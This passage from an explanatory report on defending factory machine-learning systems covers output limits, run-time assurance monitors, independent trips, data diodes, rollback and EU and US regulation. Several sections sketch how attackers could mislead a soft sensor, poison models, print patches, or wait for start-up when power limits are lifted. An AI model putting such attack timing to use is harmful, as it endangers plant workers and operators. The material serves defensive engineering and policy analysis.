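The best-known surveys of practitioners are several years old, and none focused on factories. For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Kumar and colleagues interviewed staff at 28 organisations, and those at 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems.

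Grosse and colleagues' 2022 survey found more data breaches than attacks on models. For *"Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy"* (2023), Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners to find out why companies rarely install defences. The practitioners' employers gave them little reason to work on such attacks, and they found it hard to judge the risk to their own models. A factory also has trouble judging its risk when there are no publicly recorded industrial cases.

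Comparable surveys of manufacturers from 2025 or 2026 are hard to find. The closest large one is IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, which covers 600 organisations in many industries, all of which had suffered a data breach. Of these, 13% reported a breach involving an AI model or application, and 97% of that group lacked proper controls on who could access their AI systems. The 13% figure does not apply to companies in general, and it could include cases where someone stole data through an AI application without attacking the model. Still, the missing access controls suggest that many attackers would not have needed a technique as elaborate as a gradient-based attack.

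## What limits the damage, and what do the rules require?

Equipment and procedures outside the model limit the damage, because they can keep working when the model is wrong. Adversarial training, provenance records and query limits make a model harder to mislead, corrupt or copy, but they don't help once an attacker has succeeded. From January 2027, EU law will require makers of new machinery to guard against some deliberate attacks. The US relies mainly on voluntary guidance and older workplace-safety law.

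### Limits on what a model can order

The cheapest protection is a hard limit on the commands that reach the equipment from the model. If the model outputs a value above the maximum, the PLC applies the maximum. Engineers usually also limit how fast a command can change. ENEOS put rule-based limits of this kind on its model at Yokkaichi.

Engineers have to choose the right quantity to limit. In the 350 °C reactor with the misled soft sensor, the target temperature is correct and the estimate is false, so a limit on the target does nothing. A limit on heater power works better. The reactor needs one unit of power for each degree above the 20 °C room, so holding it at 350 °C takes 330 units. If the PLC never allows more than 3% above that, or 339.9 units, the reactor can't get hotter than 359.9 °C, however false the estimate is. (This assumes that the reaction gives off no heat of its own.)

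With the limit in place, warming this reactor from room temperature to 345 °C takes just over three hours, compared with about 40 minutes at twice the usual power. Engineers would therefore probably lift the limit during start-up, and an attacker could wait for that. The limit also doesn't prevent a 5 °C error, which can still spoil the product.

### A simple controller in reserve

*Run-time assurance* adds a second controller that is simple enough for engineers to verify. The learned controller normally runs the process, while a monitor checks whether the simple one could still take over safely. If a safe takeover is about to become impossible, the monitor switches to the simple controller. The computer scientist Lui Sha described this arrangement in 2001 under the name Simplex.

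Suppose the reactor, without the power limit, must stay below 365 °C. It can heat up by at most 2 °C a minute, the monitor checks once a minute, and the simple controller needs three minutes to stop a rise. The monitor then has to switch at

365 − 2 × (1 + 3) = 357 °C.

If it waited until 364 °C, the reactor would overshoot the limit before the simple controller could stop it.

The argument depends only on the monitor, the simple controller and the physics, so nobody has to prove anything about the neural network. But the learned controller can no longer use the range from 357 to 365 °C, and the company has to maintain two controllers. The simple one will probably waste some of the energy that the learned one saved, so an attacker who keeps triggering the switch to it can still cost the plant money.

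The monitor also needs a measurement that the attacker hasn't falsified, such as the thermometer in the outlet pipe. If it used the soft sensor's false reading, it would never switch.

Much of the experience with run-time assurance comes from aircraft. The F-16 fighter has a system that takes over and pulls up when the pilot is about to fly into the ground. Engineers at a chemical plant first have to work out the equivalent safe action, because some reactions keep getting hotter after the heater is turned off.

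### Trips with their own sensors

A trip, like the one that cuts off the reactor's heater at 370 °C, does nothing until a limit is crossed. Engineers call each occasion on which it has to act a *demand*. If there are 0.1 demands a year and the trip fails 0.5% of the time, the expected number of hazardous events per year is

0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005,

or one in 2,000 years.

The 0.5% comes largely from faults that nobody notices until the next test:

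probability of failure ≈ rate of hidden faults × time between tests / 2

If a trip develops a hidden fault once in 100 years and technicians test it once a year, the probability that it is faulty at a random moment is 0.01 × 1 / 2 = 0.005. The formula divides by two because a fault has existed for half the test interval, on average, when a technician finds it.

If an attacker keeps misleading the controller and raises the demands on the trip to one a year, the rate of hazardous events becomes 1 × 0.005 = 0.005 a year, or one in 200 years. The trip still stops 199 out of 200 excursions, but hazardous events are ten times as frequent as the plant's owner believes. To get back to 0.0005 by testing alone, technicians would have to test the trip about every five weeks, and a test may require stopping production.

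One attack a year is an assumption. IEC 61508, the main international standard for functional safety, uses this kind of calculation only for trips that act no more than once a year. If attacks were more frequent, engineers would need a different calculation.

### When the trip shares the model's data

Multiplying the two numbers is valid only if the trip's failures are independent of the cause of the demand. If the trip and the controller rely on the same soft sensor and an attack falsifies its output, the trip's probability of failure is 1 instead of 0.005, and one such attack a year causes one hazardous event a year.

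A partial overlap is nearly as bad. If only one demand in ten comes from an error that also blinds the trip, one demand a year gives

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.005 = 0.1045,

or about one hazardous event in ten years. Buying a more reliable valve would hardly change this, because almost all of the total comes from the shared error.

An independent trip preferably uses a different type of sensor from the controller's, and nobody can reprogram it over the plant network. A relief valve that opens under pressure needs no software. The drawbacks are the extra equipment, the tests, and false trips that stop a plant that is running safely. Many plants reduce false trips by fitting three sensors and acting only when two agree. An attacker then has to falsify two sensors to block the trip.

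### One-way transfer out of the plant

A *data diode* is a link that physically works in only one direction. The plant's end has only a transmitter and the other end only a receiver, so no signal can be sent back. CISA and its partners recommend sending data out of the plant this way, without giving outside AI systems a standing connection into it.

With a diode in place, the receiver can't request a lost reading again, so the sender has to transmit extra copies. A model in the cloud can still forecast a failure but can't adjust a valve, which rules out some commercial products. The lighter maker would need another route for its monthly model update, perhaps a technician who carries in a signed file and tests it before installing it. The diode doesn't protect against a backdoor in that file, and it doesn't protect secrets either, because its purpose is to let data out.

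Operators can't isolate some old equipment from the rest of the network without serious operational problems, according to John Strand, owner of Black Hills Information Security, whom The IT Nerd quotes in *New report urges stronger OT security...* (2026).

### Going back to an older model

*Rollback* means replacing a suspect model with an earlier one that passed its tests. It is fastest if the earlier model is still running alongside the new one. The lighter factory could run both versions on every picture but use only the new one to reject lighters. At one lighter a second, that is 86,400 pictures a day. If the versions disagree on 0.1% of them, someone has to check about 86 pictures a day, which takes about half an hour at 20 seconds each. If the new version starts passing cracked lighters that the old one rejects, the factory can switch back within minutes.

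This takes extra computing power and some staff time, and it misses poisoning that affected both versions.

### Running without the model

If no version of the model is trustworthy, the plant has to run without it. That often means going back to conventional automation, which is much easier than working entirely by hand. At Yokkaichi, operators would have to adjust two valves again, but the PLCs would still run the rest of the tower.

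The lighter factory has no such automation to return to. If a person needs three seconds to check a lighter, keeping up with the line takes three inspectors at all times, and with only one, the line runs at a third of its speed.

Few plants could keep running for long if the conventional automation failed too. In a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours. The figure comes from The IT Nerd's account of a report by the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group. Yet the SANS Institute's *2025 State of ICS/OT Security Survey* (2025) found that nearly 20% of incidents took over a month to remediate.

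The 15% figure suggests that switching to manual is a weak plan for an attack that also disables the controllers. It doesn't measure how many plants could cope with switching off a single model, which is probably a much higher number. A company can find out whether it could cope by occasionally running a shift without the model, which reduces output somewhat but also keeps operators in practice.

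### Can a person approve every move?

Human approval works well only when decisions are slow enough to check. A planner has time to question a maintenance order, but at the refinery Buenemann describes, the model sends new targets every minute, or 1,440 times a day. Spending 20 seconds on each would take an operator eight hours a day, and after the first hundred the checks would probably become a formality. With a robot arm or a press, there is no time for human approval.

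CISA and its partners want operators and engineers involved in critical decisions, but they warn that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice.

It makes more sense for people to approve the limits in advance. An engineer decides how far and how fast the model may move the process, and the PLC enforces those limits at machine speed. The operator then approves only the exceptions. If 1% of the refinery's targets fell outside the limits, the operator would get about 14 requests a day, few enough to consider each one properly. People should also approve each new version of the model and every change to control code.

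Whoever approves a request needs some evidence that doesn't come from the model. CISA and its partners suggest training staff to check AI outputs against other sensors, voltage readings and their own senses.

### The December 2025 guidance

The guidance from CISA and its partners covers most of these protections. It has four principles:

1. *Understand AI.* Staff should learn how AI can fail, keep their manual skills and know who is responsible for what over the system's life.
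2. *Consider AI use in the OT domain.* Operators should first ask whether an established technology would do the job. If they do buy AI, the contract should require the vendor to list the software components, to report signs that the AI can give improper advice, and to let the operator switch AI features off.
3. *Establish AI governance and assurance frameworks.* Companies should assign responsibilities, audit the system, and test it away from production, ending with tests on real hardware.
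4. *Embed oversight and failsafe practices.* Operators should list every AI component, log its inputs and outputs, and plan how to bypass or replace it when it fails.

In the last two principles, the agencies advise operators to set thresholds at which the plant returns to a non-AI system, and to add the AI's new ways of failing to their existing safety procedures and incident plans. The agencies also state, "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety."

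They also admit that operators have little to build on. Current international AI standards are broadly designed for IT, AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards of industrial plants, and it is an open question whether tools that explain a model's decisions are good enough for OT. The guidance is voluntary. It gives few numbers outside a fictional example about a generator, so a plant manager could follow it and still not know what error rate is acceptable.

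### The EU's Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It targets makers of new machines, so factories generally don't have to rebuild existing ones. But a company that substantially modifies a machine may have to take on the maker's duties.

Several of its requirements bear on attacks:

- Makers must protect safety-critical software and data against "accidental or intentional corruption", and the machine must collect evidence of changes to its software.
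- Control systems must withstand, where appropriate to the risks, "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation.
- Neither operators nor the machine itself may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.
- A machine with "self-evolving behaviour" must not act outside its defined task and movement space, which is a hard limit in legal form.

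Poisoned training data and a tampered model file both count as "corruption" if safety depends on them. A printed patch corrupts no software or data, so the regulation would cover it only as a foreseeable malicious attempt. After so many published experiments, a maker could hardly call patches unforeseeable. But the regulation doesn't specify how many patches a camera must withstand or how to test its resistance.

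The rules are stricter for learned safety functions than for conventional ones. A *notified body*, an independent organisation that a government has approved for the task, must assess safety components with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning. The maker of a conventional device that detects people can declare its own product compliant if it fully applies harmonised standards that cover all the requirements, according to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). It is debatable whether "self-evolving" includes a model whose parameters stay fixed after training. If it doesn't, many camera models would be exempt from the stricter procedure, although a fixed model is as easy to fool with a patch as one that keeps learning.

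In January, CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) asked the Commission on manufacturers' behalf to postpone the cybersecurity requirements until 11 December 2027, arguing that the requirements were unclear and the standards would come too late. ETUC, the European trade union confederation, strongly opposed a delay, and in April the Commission said it did not foresee a delay. EN 50742, the standard that is supposed to show makers how to protect machines against corruption, was due in October 2026, three months before the requirements were due to apply.

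### The AI Act after the Digital Omnibus

The EU's AI Act deals with attacks on models more directly than the other laws. Article 15 requires *high-risk* AI systems to resist attempts to exploit their weaknesses, and lists poisoned training data, poisoned pretrained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality.

For machinery, however, Article 15 won't apply directly. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an EU regulation that amended the AI Act in July 2026, moved machinery to a list of products that follow their own sector's rules. EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, explains that manufacturers should therefore not need a separate assessment under the Act. Instead, the Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect those of the Act, including Article 15. These must apply by 2 August 2028.

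For about 18 months, new machines have to meet the Machinery Regulation's general requirements on corruption and malicious attempts, but none that name evasion or poisoning.

Pressure equipment stays on the list of products to which the AI Act applies directly, so a safety device that uses machine learning on a pressurised reactor could fall under Article 15 itself, also from 2 August 2028. The Omnibus's other date, 2 December 2027, applies to uses that the Act lists separately, such as safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity.

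Most factory models are not high-risk in this sense. A model that inspects lighters or schedules repairs normally has no safety function in a machine, so Article 15 wouldn't protect the lighter factory from its shell supplier.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software with digital elements, which includes many industrial controllers and edge computers. Its reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). Manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product, and a full notification within 72 hours. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) reports that a final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available.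 For a severe incident, the final report is due within a month. The Act's main requirements take effect on 11 December 2027.

These requirements mostly concern ordinary security, such as access control, encryption and updates. They would make it harder to steal or replace a model file. The rules fit a blind spot in a neural network less well, because there may never be a fix to start the 14-day period. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the manufacturer's declaration covers them. According to a recital of the AI Act, the risk assessment should also consider data poisoning and adversarial attacks.

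### Standards for AI in safety functions

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advised against using AI to correct faults in all but the lowest grade of safety software. ISO and IEC took a more detailed approach in 2024 with the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469. It grades AI by how closely it is involved in safety:

- The AI is part of the safety function, like a camera model that stops a press.
- Engineers use AI only while developing the safety function.
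- The AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often a trip has to act.
- Separation keeps the AI from affecting the safety function at all.

The misled controller that raised demands from 0.1 to one a year belongs in the third group, so engineers can't ignore a model just because it has no safety role.

The report also sorts AI technology by whether existing safety standards can cover it. A linear soft sensor might pass as ordinary software, while a large neural network would need additional methods or might have no accepted route to approval. The report discusses malicious inputs, but as a technical report it sets no requirements. A follow-up specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to set them.

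### Which rules cover a manipulated model?

| Rule | Status or date | Deliberate manipulation of a model |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | 2 August 2028 for AI in products; for machinery, only through added requirements | Yes, it names poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality, but only for high-risk systems |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Partly: corruption of software and data, and foreseeable malicious attempts, if they endanger people |
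| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting since 11 September 2026; the rest from 11 December 2027 | Mainly product and network security |
| IEC 62443 | In use | Network and system security |
| IEC 61508 | In use | Mainly accidental faults |
| ISO 10218 | New edition since 2025 | Accidents, plus cybersecurity where it affects the robot's safety |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published 2024, not binding | Discusses it without setting requirements |

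The binding rules on manipulation mostly concern injury, so a manufacturer that wants protection against scrap or stolen know-how has to write it into its contracts with suppliers and vendors.

### The US position

The United States has no federal law that sets security requirements for machine learning in factories. Its main documents on the subject, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the guidance from CISA and its partners, are voluntary.

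Older safety law still applies. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires plants that hold large amounts of certain hazardous chemicals to analyse what could go wrong and to review changes to their technology before making them. Using a machine-learning model to control a valve would probably count as such a change. The rule doesn't mention AI or cyberattacks, so a plant could complete the analysis without considering either.

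Employers must also keep workplaces free of "recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious harm. A company could argue that an attack on a factory's model isn't a recognized hazard, because no such attack has been publicly confirmed. That argument has been weaker since December 2025, when CISA and its partners warned in writing that attackers can manipulate AI to bypass safety measures.
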